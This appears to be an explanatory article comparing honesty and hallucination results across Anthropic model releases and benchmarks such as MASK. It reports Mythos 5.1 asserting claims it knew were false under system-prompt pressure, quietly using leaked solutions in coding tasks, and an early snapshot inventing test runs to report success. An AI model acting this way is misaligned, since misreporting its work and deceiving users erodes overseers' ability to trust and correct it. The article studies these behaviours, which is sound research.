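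Anthropic's net score for Mythos 5.1 corresponds to an index of 57, above the 43 that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 on the full original benchmark. Anthropic used only the published questions and tested the model without Fable's safeguards. The published questions may also have been easier, or the model may have seen some of them in training, since the first published set had been online since November 2025. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from only one of the two organisations.

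Mythos 5.1 also did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated belief. Its honesty rate was lower than that of any Claude model released since Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of earlier results, reports honesty rates of 95.4% for Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow system prompts that asked it to assert things such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids, so a tendency to guess doesn't seem to explain this fall. The model recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false, but went along with them partly because it judged them to be "low-harm". MASK counts this as lying, and it fits the narrow definition of dishonesty if the user is meant to believe the claim. But writing a conspiracy theory on request is a different problem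 from inventing a birthday the model doesn't know.

Mythos 5.1 fabricated more about the world, but other kinds of honesty improved. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of each model, in which one AI set up situations and the responses were scored for various faults. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files and earlier messages less often than previous models, was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task, and was less sycophantic.

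The improvement did not extend to every test of disclosure. In some coding tasks, Anthropic left the solution somewhere the model could find it, such as in a newer copy of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. This rate was lower than Mythos Preview's and higher than Mythos 5's, though the difference from Mythos 5 could be due to chance.

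One example suggests that some fabrication is also dishonest in the narrow sense. An early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run the game. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into text, and the translation at that point described an invented account of an experiment that never happened. Anthropic chose this session from transcripts that mostly already looked concerning, so the example can't show how common such cases are. The translation could be wrong, but it is hard to see how the model could have sincerely misremembered a test that appears nowhere in the conversation.

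### Comparing the releases

The table summarises the direction of each change. "More" and "fewer" describe the change on most, but not always all, of the factual benchmarks in a comparison. A dash means the text of the two system cards doesn't state a direction.

| Comparison | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstention | Honesty on MASK | Reporting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 against earlier Opus models | – | Fewer | More | Higher | Better |
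| Mythos 5 against Opus 4.8 | More | More | Less | Lower | Slightly worse |
| Mythos 5 against Mythos Preview | More | Similar | Less | Lower | – |
| Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5 | More | More | Less | Lower | Fewer false claims of success |

The table has no column for expressed confidence because none of these tests scored it. Artificial Analysis does ask models for a confidence score with every answer on another benchmark, HLE-Diamond, but the results it says it reports are for accuracy. Publishing the calibration of the confidence scores would presumably take little extra work.

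The first two rows give some evidence that honesty is a single trait, but both include Opus 4.8, so they could reflect one unusually cautious model instead of two separate cases of traits moving together. Opus 4.8 abstained more, fabricated less, resisted pressure better and reported more failures than earlier Opus models, and Mythos 5 then moved in the opposite direction on all four measures. If the measures were independent and each equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model one time in eight.

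Even a repeated pattern wouldn't show that one trait influences another, because Anthropic trains Claude for several of these traits at once. All of the scores could rise because Anthropic improved the training data for each trait.

The last row is more informative because the measures disagree. Mythos 5.1 gave more wrong answers but made fewer false claims about finishing its work, which is hard to explain if a single level of honesty controls both. However, the row doesn't show which part of the training made the two measures diverge.

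Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was more prone to hallucination and worse at recalling facts than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from DeepLearning.AI. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, by contrast, knowledge and fabrication both increased. Opus 5 is cheaper than Fable 5, and a difference in size could explain its weaker recall even if the two models had the same honesty training.

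### Correlations across many models

A correlation between accuracy and the hallucination rate across the 86 models Artificial Analysis had tested when it launched version 1.1 would partly reflect arithmetic, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Comparing right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions would be better, although these shares still depend on each other because they must add up to 100%.

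Like the models Ren and colleagues tested on MASK, the 86 entries are hardly independent, and some models appear several times with different amounts of reasoning. Comparing models within each developer would help, but it would leave few cases per developer.

Released models are more useful for ruling out strong claims, which doesn't require knowing how the developers trained them. Gemini 4 Carbon knows a lot and still declines many questions, so greater knowledge doesn't have to bring more guessing. A model also doesn't have to be knowledgeable to avoid fabrication, as MiniCPM5-1B shows.

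To learn about causes, outsiders would need results from before and after a particular stage of training. Developers could provide these; Anthropic, for example, keeps snapshots of its models from various points in training. Asking each snapshot the same factual questions, having it state its confidence, and then challenging each answer would at least show at which stage the four behaviours changed.
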